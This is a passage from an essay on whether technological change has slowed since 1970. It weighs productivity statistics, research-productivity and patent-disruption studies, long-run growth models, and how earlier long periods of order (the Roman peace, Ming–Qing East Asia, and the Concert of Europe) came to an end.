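TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share of costs × capital growth) − (labour's share of costs × labour growth)

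For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of American private business outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 percent, and labour, adjusted for workers' age and education, grew by 1.1 percent. These figures imply that capital made up about 38 percent of costs and labour about 62 percent.

- Capital contributed 0.38 × 2.7 = 1.0 points.
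- Labour contributed 0.62 × 1.1 = 0.7 points.
- That leaves 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9 points for TFP. The bureau's own figure, which it calculates before rounding, is 0.8.

Output per hour, or labour productivity, rose by 2.2 percent in the same year. It rose faster than TFP mainly because each worker had more equipment and software. A firm that buys each employee a second computer may raise output per hour without any new technology.

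The table combines Gordon's estimates for the whole economy, as MIT Technology Review reported them, with Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for private business. The last row comes from the bureau's 2026 release.

| Coverage | Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| | 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| | 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| | 2004–2014 | 0.40% |
| Private business | 1948–1960 | 1.7% |
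| | 1960–1973 | 2.0% |
| | 1973–1981 | 0.0% |
| | 1981–1997 | 0.7% |
| | 1997–2005 | 1.7% |
| | 2005–2018 | 0.4% |
| | 2019–2025 | 1.0% |

By Gordon's estimates, the same labour and capital produced about two and a half times as much in 1970 as in 1920, but only a third more in 2014 than in 1970. The official figures show nearly the same slowdown, with this output growing by an average of 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.7 percent from 1973 to 2018.

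The slowdown was interrupted, however, from 1997 to 2005, when official total factor productivity grew as fast as it had in the 1950s. Output per hour then grew by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, the slowest rate of any decade in recorded American history, according to Gordon and Sayed (2024). They nonetheless conclude that talk of "secular stagnation" has been overstated. Growth in output per hour has picked up again since 2023, to 2.5 percent a year, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). It is still unclear how much of this faster growth is due to AI.

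Other rich countries slowed down too. Gordon gives labour productivity growth in Western Europe as 4.8 percent a year in 1950–1970 and 0.6 percent in 2006–2016. The early growth was fast partly because Western Europe was rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that Americans already used, so some slowing was inevitable. But the pattern makes it hard to blame the American slowdown on American policy alone.

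### What TFP misses

The remainder includes the effects of changes in regulation and demand, and any measurement errors, as well as technology and management. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "the measure of our ignorance", a remark quoted in Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021). The official figure for 1973 to 1981 is zero. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 are a more likely reason for much of that bad result than a complete halt in technological improvement, since the first personal computers went on sale in those years.

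TFP growth in a single year can be positive or negative depending on whether it is adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, TFP rose by 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026 before this adjustment, but fell by 0.4 percent after it. American technology almost certainly didn't get worse that year, so averages over a decade or more are a much safer guide to technological change than figures for single years.

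Free digital services are a popular explanation for the missing growth. GDP counts a paper map that a driver buys but leaves out most of the value of a free map on a phone. In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published surveys asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $3,600 for digital maps. By that measure, search engines alone would more than make up for the output lost to the productivity slowdown between 2005 and 2018, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker, which is around $7,300 a year.

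That argument also applies to older technology. People in 1950 would have demanded a fortune to give up running water or penicillin, and GDP counted only the price of each. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, GDP must omit more of the benefits of new technology now than it did then. Gordon thinks it omits less, because the biggest omissions, such as the fall in infant mortality, came before 1970. Google also dates from 1998, so people already had free search during the boom before the latest slowdown.

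Improvements in quality cause a similar error. If a car costs 5 percent more this year but is 5 percent better, a statistician who ignores the improvement will record inflation instead of growth. American statisticians had no consumer price index for cars before 1936, and they have since become much better at adjusting for quality. Here too, the older figures probably understate progress more than recent ones do.

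The delay between invention and use is a stronger objection. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that Edison opened his first American public power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't supply about half until around 1920. Factory owners first had to replace buildings designed around a single steam engine and its belts. The computer boom of the late 1990s fits the same pattern, since it came about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

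Such a boom is also hard to recognise while it is happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a statistical model to data ending in 1997, and the result left real doubt that a boom had started, although the boom is obvious in hindsight. Still, computers have now had more than fifty years to raise productivity. If their main effect came between 1995 and 2005, as Gordon believes, it was smaller and shorter than electricity's.

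### Research effort per unit of progress

Some economists have looked at how much work each advance takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year. The paper found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and in some areas of medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor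 of 41 since the 1930s.

The method measures progress in percentages. Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that TFP normally rises by a constant amount each year. If so, its percentage growth must fall as the total grows, and some of the decline in research productivity results from the formula. Technologies with long statistical records may also be misleading cases because they tend to be mature. If researchers leave an old field for a new one, the old field can look exhausted while overall progress continues.

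The study concerns the cost of progress more than its speed. Chips kept improving by about 35 percent a year throughout the period that Cowen calls slow, but the improvement was much more expensive than before and was confined to a small part of the economy. According to a Cato Institute volume on the slowdown, industries producing information technology made up 2.5 percent of postwar output but accounted for most TFP growth after the early 1970s.

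### Breakthrough patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to measure invention itself by comparing the wording of American patents since 1840. A patent scored highly if its wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, which suggests that it was new and that others built on it. They counted the top tenth as breakthroughs.

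Breakthroughs came in waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The last wave fits poorly with the stagnation thesis because it falls in the middle of the supposed slowdown.

But the last wave may partly reflect changes in the law. American courts made it easier to patent software and living organisms in the early 1980s, and the number of patents granted each year rose from about 62,000 in 1980 to 220,000 in 2010. New fields also bring new vocabulary, so a minor patent that used the word "internet" early could look like a breakthrough. And a count of patents cannot show whether an invention mattered as much as the electric motor.

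### Disruptive papers and patents

The most disputed evidence comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become much less "disruptive". They used the CD index, which looks at what later authors cite in the five years after a work appears:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite only the discovery, and its score approaches 1. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2.

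Across about 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. Across 3.9 million patents, it fell by between 79 and 92 percent from 1980 to 2010, depending on the technology. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, but the average fell because the number of ordinary works grew so much.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline in disruption scores to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives it a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left 972,161 papers with perfect scores out of the original study's charts, though its averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents with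 perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Older records contain more of these errors, so better record-keeping would look like falling disruption. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that Holst and colleagues had used a much worse database for most of their tests on papers. A fifth of the records that could be matched to other databases were not research. The sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which don't cite other work. The original study used Web of Science instead. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it recorded the references properly for 45 of those.

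Park and colleagues also ran their critics' regression, which adjusts for works without references, on the original data. The scores still fell, by 0.08 for papers and 0.16 for patents. The drop for patents is slightly larger than the gap in scores between an average patent and the 37 landmark patents since 1980 on a list that Kelly's group compiled.

This answers much of the complaint about missing references, especially for patents, where even Holst and colleagues had found some decline, but it doesn't deal with changes in how people cite. Reference lists have become much longer, which raises R for almost every paper. If R in the example above rose from 12 to 92, the score would drop from 0.2 to 0.04, even though the paper's own citations stayed the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this objection and adds that most scores lie in a very narrow range.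 A fall of 15.5 percentile points, which Park and colleagues also report, may therefore be a small change in the index itself.

Average disruptiveness probably fell somewhat. But the number of highly disruptive works held steady, so the fall is weak evidence that technology changed more slowly.

### The case for fast change

In his reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz asked how much of human history had seen faster technological change than the last fifty years. He grew up with rotary telephones and almost no computers, and most people he knows now spend their days on phones, computers and the internet. Very little of history had seen faster change, since growth before 1800 was close to zero. Gordon would say that Americans saw more change between 1870 and 1970, so he and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about which period to compare with the last fifty years.

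In 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, the economist Daron Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review that Gordon's critique of the optimists was healthy, but that he found it very hard to believe there was a shortage of innovation. He said new inventions might not have raised productivity yet, but the ones close to use were "amazingly rich".

People have also taken up new technologies faster. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The gap was more than a century for steam and motor ships, and under twenty years for personal computers and the internet. Within the United States, electric light took thirty years to spread from 3 percent of homes to 68 percent, while smartphone ownership rose from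 35 percent of adults in 2011 to 81 percent in 2019.

Some of this acceleration is an effect of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 therefore cannot show a delay of more than twenty years, and Comin and Hobijn's statistical model can only partly correct for this. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but still use them much less intensively than rich countries do.

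How fast people adopt a technology also depends on what they already have. Electricity companies had to wire every street, whereas smartphone buyers already had mains power and could use an existing mobile network. Adoption speed shows how easy a technology was to adopt, but it may be a poor measure of how much it changed people's lives. Many households were quick to buy a microwave oven, for example, but didn't live very differently afterward.

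### Productivity, daily life and weapons

Cowen's phrase covers at least three claims: that productivity growth slowed, that daily life changed less, and that military technology stood still. There is good evidence that productivity growth slowed. Gordon's estimates and the official figures both show the slowdown, other rich countries had one too, and nobody has shown that measurement errors grew enough to explain it.

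But productivity growth slowed only after about 1970, and in the previous 25 years it was among the fastest on record. Television spread from 9 percent of American homes in 1950 to about 95 percent in 1970, and the same decades brought the polio vaccine, jet airliners, the contraceptive pill and the moon landings. The American security order took shape and thrived during this rapid technological change, so even if the stasis must end, as Cowen predicts, a new burst of change need not destroy that order. However, the United States led the world in most of those technologies, and it might fare worse if another country led the next ones.

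The claim that daily life changed less after 1970 is about half right, since it is true of American houses, roads and kitchens. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of his book, Gordon dates the shift from "revolution to evolution" to 1940, a generation before productivity slowed. Commercial air travel, for example, grew out of an engine that people already used in cars.

The claim that technology changed slowly after 1970 is much less true of communication and office work. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and his colleagues found that 39 percent of the heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online, which hardly any couples did before 1995. American life expectancy also rose faster after 1970. It rose by less than three years between 1950 and 1970 and by about six between 1970 and 2000, largely because far fewer people died of heart disease.

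The claim is wrong outside the rich countries. About 17 percent of China's people lived in towns and cities in 1970, and more than 60 percent did by 2020. Hundreds of millions of Chinese families got electric appliances, indoor plumbing, a telephone and a car within one or two generations. The inventions were old, but they changed those families' lives as radically as anything in Gordon's special century. Cowen fairly limits his description to "most Americans at least", but China's transformation also did more than anything else to narrow the American lead in power.

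Military technology advanced both before and after 1970. Between 1945 and 1970, the superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and submarines that could launch them. After 1970, the biggest gains were in accuracy. American aircraft had flown more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, most of them with unguided bombs, before a single raid with laser-guided bombs brought it down in May 1972. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

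Nuclear missiles improved in the same way. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is roughly proportional to

yield^(2/3) ÷ (typical miss distance)²

The first American submarine-launched missile, Polaris, typically missed by about 1,800 metres in 1960. Trident II, which entered service in 1990, misses by about 120 metres. That 15-fold gain in accuracy makes a warhead of the same yield 15² = 225 times more effective against a silo. Over those thirty years, submarine missiles went from threatening mainly cities to threatening the other side's missiles, although nuclear weapons looked much the same to the public.

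These changes did not end the long peace. Submarines at sea remained very hard to find, so both sides kept their second-strike forces. Precision weapons helped the United States most at first, which is partly why its lead looked so large in the 1990s. Other countries have since acquired them. In Ukraine, both armies use drones costing a few hundred dollars to destroy tanks worth millions, and by several estimates drones now cause most of the casualties.

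## The same decades compared with the whole of economic history

Technological change since 1970 looks slow compared with the hundred years before, but far faster than in most of human history. Over such long periods, researchers usually measure economic output, which is only a rough guide to technology, because nobody can calculate total factor productivity for ancient farms. Until about 1800, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep mostly increased the population rather than income per person, so total output shows early progress better than output per person does.

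### Growth since 5000 BC

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economic historian Bradford De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The table gives the average annual growth that his figures imply.

| Period | World output | Output per person | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC–1500 | 0.07% | 0.005% | 950 years |
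| 1500–1800 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 190 years |
| 1800–1950 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 49 years |
| 1950–2000 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 18 years |

World economic growth has stayed close to its latest rate. Output grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to double over the period, according to the data David Roodman (2020) used in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

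Even the years that Cowen calls slow were fast by the standards of economic history. On De Long's figures, world output per person grew by 1.6 percent a year between 1970 and 2000, more than twice the rate of 1800–1950 and over 300 times the rate of the farming era. The rate was also slightly higher than the 1.5 percent of 1875–1970, nearly the same hundred years that Gordon considers unique. The slowdown Gordon describes happened in rich countries, and rapid growth in China and other poor countries offset much of it in the world figures.

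These rates probably understate modern growth, because they ignore the value of new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, and he wrote that he would be extremely unhappy to lose them all even if he kept his income. His preferred figures therefore multiply the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. With that adjustment, output per person grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1950 and 2000.

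The early figures are largely guesswork. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita Maddison Project Database* (2025) warns that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900. De Long inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth, because the two had risen together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. His population series stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300, so his method makes people in 1300 a third poorer than people in 1000, although nobody measured either group's income. In an alternative series, he assumed that incomes did not change before 1500.

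Maddison, in *The World Economy*, similarly found no gain in income per person in the first thousand years AD and a gain of about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820, or 0.05 percent a year. His agreement with De Long is weak confirmation because both relied partly on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison drew heavily on it for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), and De Long's population figures come partly from it. McEvedy and Jones themselves wrote that they had "not often" just pulled their numbers out of the sky.

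The main contrast would hold even if the estimates were far off. One estimate of world population in 5000 BC is eight times the usual one. If it were right, output in the farming era would have grown by 0.04 percent a year instead of 0.07, and growth since 1950 would still have been about a hundred times faster.

But low average growth did not mean uneventful lives. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* objects that ancient people lived through good years, famines, growing towns and wars, none of which show up when economists compare dates thousands of years apart.

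### Karnofsky's limit

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this long record to argue almost the opposite of Cowen's claim. He drew two charts of the world economy from the same data. The chart that begins in 1950 shows a steady line that seems likely to continue, while the one that begins in 5000 BC is nearly flat for thousands of years and then almost vertical.

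He then asked how long growth of 2 percent a year, his estimate for the richest economies, could last. After 8,200 years, the economy would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, he divided its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

(4.5 × 10^12 solar masses × 2 × 10^30 kg) ÷ (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5 × 10^69

Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's. The calculation's assumptions favour growth. They include a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treat every atom as hydrogen, the lightest kind. They also make the whole galaxy available, though people could not reach most of it in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. Growth of 1 percent a year would only delay the problem, to about 16,000 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would require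 the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more material, for example by writing better songs. Karnofsky addresses this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is reasonable for the next few centuries, but it is hard to see how such growth could reach six world economies per atom. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it would require people to change their lives and societies far more than they have in all of history so far, in which case the future would not resemble the present anyway.

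He concludes that growth as fast as today's is a brief episode, which must end in stagnation, in an explosion of even faster growth that soon reaches the limits, or in collapse. He seems right that the episode is brief, but his calculation gives only a latest possible date for its end, and that date is very distant. Another two centuries of 2 percent growth would make the economy 52 times larger, which is still far below the limit. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he responds to readers who found the limit too remote. He imagines an observer billions of years old, to whom modern growth has only just begun. Such an observer could call the present unusual, but would have no reason to expect this growth to end this century.

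### Models of faster growth

Two models do suggest a change within a lifetime. One is from Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Cowen's cyclical view of history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the past two million years into three modes, each with its own constant growth rate:

- Hunting, in which output doubled every 224,000 years.
- Farming, in which it doubled every 909 years.
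- Industry, in which it will double every 6.3 years once the transition from farming is complete.

In Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small part of the economy and grows faster than the rest until it dominates. Farming populations, for example, grew for several thousand years before they produced more than hunters did. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode arrives and the pattern holds, the economy will double every one to two weeks.

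Hanson had only three jumps to generalise from, and one of them came from comparing growth among hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. His dates for the next mode depend heavily on his assumptions. One method gave 1976 or 1996, both past when he wrote, and another gave 2067 or 2075. In the final version of the paper, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

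The industrial part of the model has overestimated growth since then. Hanson's formula implies that world output would have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as the economy moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Output actually doubled, or grew perhaps 2.3-fold with De Long's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include.

Roodman's model has no separate stages. Growth depends on the size of the economy:

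growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate, and if B is above zero, it grows faster as it gets larger. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next two take 14 and 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. Taken literally, the model implies that output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date.

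Growth accelerated because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field. If people double their labour, capital and skills in one generation, output should double. If they also double the productivity of their technology, output quadruples, and the next generation has four times as much to invest in all of these.

Roodman treats his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could soar or crash, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of a boom.

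He also tested how well the model predicted each observation from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of his simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Growth in recent decades has therefore been fast compared with the Middle Ages but slow compared with a trend of continual acceleration, which gives Cowen some unexpected support.

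Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) dates the break to 1960. That year, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues projected, half in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. For most of history, more output had supported more people, who had more ideas, but in the twentieth century families in most of the world began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume.

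### One break or steady acceleration

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to support a trend of continual acceleration. He traces the standard population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an old book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as continual acceleration does. A single transition would also give much less reason to expect another.

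Changing just one of De Long's population figures can turn an acceleration in growth into a slowdown. The figures for world population are 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population growth rose from 0.04 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.06 percent afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, which is 50 percent higher, growth instead fell from 0.04 percent to 0.03 percent. An error of that size is quite possible.

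The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied below Garfinkel's post that bad data should make people more uncertain, not more confident in a single break. He pointed out that the best data, which start in 1500, show growth rising over several centuries. De Long's figures support this, with world output growing by about 0.3 percent a year in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 0.6 percent in the eighteenth, 1.2 percent in the nineteenth and 3.0 percent in the twentieth. However, a single industrial transition could produce the same pattern if it began in a few countries and spread slowly to the rest.

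In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes and that all of them may be in the past. But he noted that past episodes do not rule out another, since Hanson forecast one using a model with separate stages. Garfinkel's criticism seems to defeat any claim that a new explosion is due by a particular date, but it does not show that one is unlikely.

### Too slow or too fast

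Cowen and Karnofsky both call the present unusual, but they measure different things against different baselines. Cowen compares the present with the century before 1970, while Karnofsky compares it with the millennia before 1800. Their claims are compatible because change can be slow compared with the first period and fast compared with the second.

The choice of baseline matters more for predictions. On Cowen's baseline, frequent inventions on the scale of electricity are normal, so radical change from AI would be a return to normal. If almost no growth is normal, as it is on Karnofsky's baseline, a return to normal would be a far deeper stagnation than the one Cowen described in 2011. Karnofsky thinks faster growth is more likely than stagnation because he looks at the trend in growth rates instead of their long-run average, a position that depends on the weakest data in the dispute.

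These writers also mean different things when they say the present can't last. Cowen tells people deciding about AI now that the stasis will end whatever they do. Karnofsky's limit on how long growth can continue supports that claim only over thousands of years. Hanson and Roodman give earlier dates, but both of their models predicted faster growth in recent decades than actually occurred.

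## Earlier long periods of order and what ended them

Growth models leave out politics, so they cannot show how a political order ends. Earlier orders are a more direct guide, although Cowen's post does not discuss any. Three of the best known are the Roman peace, East Asia under Chinese primacy, and Europe between Waterloo and the First World War. All three lasted longer than the American order has so far. If new technology usually ended such periods, Cowen would have good reason to expect the same this time.

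### The Roman peace

Historians usually date the Roman peace from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, to the death of Marcus Aurelius in AD 180, a span of 206 years. At its largest, the empire covered about five million square kilometres around the Mediterranean and had perhaps 60 million people or more.

The Roman peace held mostly in the empire's interior. Augustus's armies campaigned somewhere almost every year, and later emperors conquered Britain and Dacia, roughly modern Romania. In AD 69 four men held the throne in turn while their legions fought in northern Italy. Three large Jewish revolts also broke out. The Roman historian Cassius Dio put Jewish battle deaths in the last, from 132 to 136, at 580,000, which many modern historians think is too high. Still, a family in southern Gaul could go several generations without seeing a hostile army. Technology changed slowly throughout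 the period.

In the last decades of the peace, in 165 and 166, Roman soldiers returning from a war against Parthia, the rival empire to the east, spread a disease now called the Antonine Plague. In *Pox Romana*, Colin Elliott (2024) thinks it may have been an extinct relative of smallpox and finds at least two major outbreaks by 190. He treats it as a catalyst for the empire's later troubles, not their sole cause. Silver coin output fell during the outbreaks and then recovered.

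Estimates of the Antonine Plague's death toll vary widely. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical review, gives 7 to 10 million deaths, or about 20 percent of the empire's population. These figures are consistent only if the empire had 35 to 50 million people, fewer than most historians believe. *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* (Karasaridis and Chalupa, 2025) simulated the spread of smallpox, measles and two forms of plague through a city of 923,406 people between 165 and 189. In the simulations, the overall death rate rose by at most 7 percent. But none of the four diseases was identified as the likely cause, and the simulations did not match Dio's report of up to 2,000 deaths a day in Rome around 189. The low result may therefore come from modelling the wrong disease.

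Local evidence suggests that the plague did serious damage in at least some places. *Three hundred years of Palmyrene history* found that production of funerary portraits in the Syrian city of Palmyra dropped suddenly at the time of the plague and took about a generation to recover. But evidence from one city cannot establish what happened across the empire. In *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues criticise the historian Kyle Harper for ignoring the controversy and presenting the plague as a simple catastrophe.

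The frontier gave way at about the same time. Rome had moved three legions from the Rhine and Danube to fight Parthia, and Germanic peoples began crossing the Danube in the Marcomannic Wars of 166 to 180. They reached Italy, which no foreign army had invaded for more than 250 years. The evidence conflicts on whether the climate was to blame, as some writers argue. *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy* reports that temperatures in southern Italy fell from about AD 100. But *Climate variability and Germanic settlement dynamics in the Middle Danube region* found that farming conditions along the Danube were best in the second century. Bad harvests are therefore not an obvious cause of the invasions.

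Succession was the other problem. For most of the second century, emperors had no surviving sons and adopted capable adults as heirs. In 180, Marcus left the throne to his 18-year-old son Commodus, whose murder in 192 led to four years of civil war. The winner restored order. The worst breakdown came after 235, when more than twenty emperors ruled in fifty years. The end of the Roman peace can therefore be dated to 180, 193 or 235, but new technology played little part in any of these events.

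### East Asia under the Ming and Qing

The political scientist David Kang argues that East Asia had a much longer peace. *Pax Sinica*, Turchin's review of Kang's book, dates this peace from the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 to 1841, during the First Opium War. In those 473 years, Kang counts only two wars between the region's four main states, China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan. The Ming invaded Vietnam in 1406 and withdrew about twenty years later, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592 and fought Korean and Chinese armies there until 1598.

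Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, attribute this peace to a hierarchy that all four states accepted. Korean and Vietnamese rulers sent tribute missions to the Chinese emperor, who recognised them as kings and usually left them alone. In their view, the order rested on shared Confucian culture as well as China's size. ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, an interview with Kang, contrasts this great-power peace with near-constant war in medieval Europe.

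Historians of China's wars dispute this picture of peace. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston counted about 300 external wars in the 276 years of Ming rule, most of them against Mongols and other peoples of the northern frontier. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor. The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, destroyed the Dzungar Mongols in the 1750s. Most of the perhaps 600,000 Dzungars were massacred, died of smallpox or fled. In *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, Hui quotes the historian Morris Rossabi as saying that the frequency of war disproves the whole thesis, but points out that Kang claimed peace only among the major states.

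That limit makes East Asia look peaceful by excluding the neighbours China fought most, much as accounts of a long peace since 1945 leave out the Vietnam War. Even among the four states, the number of wars depends on definitions. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, before they ruled China, and a Qing army briefly occupied Hanoi in 1788. USC Dornsife's *Early Modern East Asian Dataset* notes that researchers had almost no systematic data on these conflicts. Kang and his colleagues drew on Chinese and Korean records, whose writers had reasons to describe a war as the punishment of rebels.

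Tokugawa Japan was even more peaceful. Tokugawa Ieyasu finished unifying the country between 1600 and 1615, and after government troops crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had almost no organised warfare for more than two centuries. The shogunate, the military government in Edo (now Tokyo), required the regional lords to live in the city part of the time and leave their families there as hostages when they went home. It also restricted foreign trade and banned large ships. Farming, printing and commerce improved, but weapons changed little.

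The case that technology ended a long period of order is strongest in East Asia. In January 1841 the British steamer *Nemesis*, which had an iron hull and drew less than two metres of water, attacked Chinese positions in the shallow channels below Canton. The next year steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze, and the Qing asked for terms after British forces blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that the country open its ports.

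In both countries, though, domestic problems turned defeat into collapse. China's population had more than doubled since 1700, and a long rebellion at the turn of the century had already emptied the treasury. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people, far more than the Opium Wars did. China also remained at the head of the regional hierarchy for some time, losing Vietnam to France in 1885 and Korea's allegiance only in 1895, after a war with Japan. The arrival of steamships began the crisis in Japan, but the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, old enemies of the Tokugawa, bought thousands of foreign rifles and overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

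### Europe between 1815 and 1914

After defeating Napoleon, the great powers agreed to settle disputes through conferences, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. It worked well in 1830, when Belgium broke away from the Netherlands. Any of the powers could have gained from intervening alone, but they met in London and eventually guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Meanwhile, the British navy controlled the sea routes.

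Great powers fought four wars with one another during this order, including the Crimean War and the two through which Prussia united Germany. That is twice as many as Kang counts in East Asia. The wars were small by later standards. According to Correlates of War figures, they killed about 535,000 soldiers in total, compared with roughly 8.6 million in the First World War.

The Crimean War did more damage to the Concert than one would guess from its death toll. Austria threatened to join Russia's enemies, even though Russian troops had rescued it from a Hungarian revolution only a few years earlier. Russia then stood aside while Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 and changed Europe's borders. If the order means the Concert, it arguably ended in 1854, after 39 years. The usual end date of 1914 applies only if the order means the absence of a general war.

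Technology changed faster in this century than in any before it. Railways, telegraphs, cheap steel and electric light all arrived while the order held, which suggests that radical change and political calm can coexist. New weapons helped Prussia at Königgrätz in 1866, where its soldiers could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians. But the French had the better rifle in 1870 and still lost, partly because Prussia had better artillery and organised its railways and reserves more effectively.

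The spread of industry did most to weaken Britain's position. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States made about four times as much. Germany made so much partly because of a process that two British cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, developed in the late 1870s. It made good steel from high-phosphorus ore, which Germany had in abundance after taking part of Lorraine from France.

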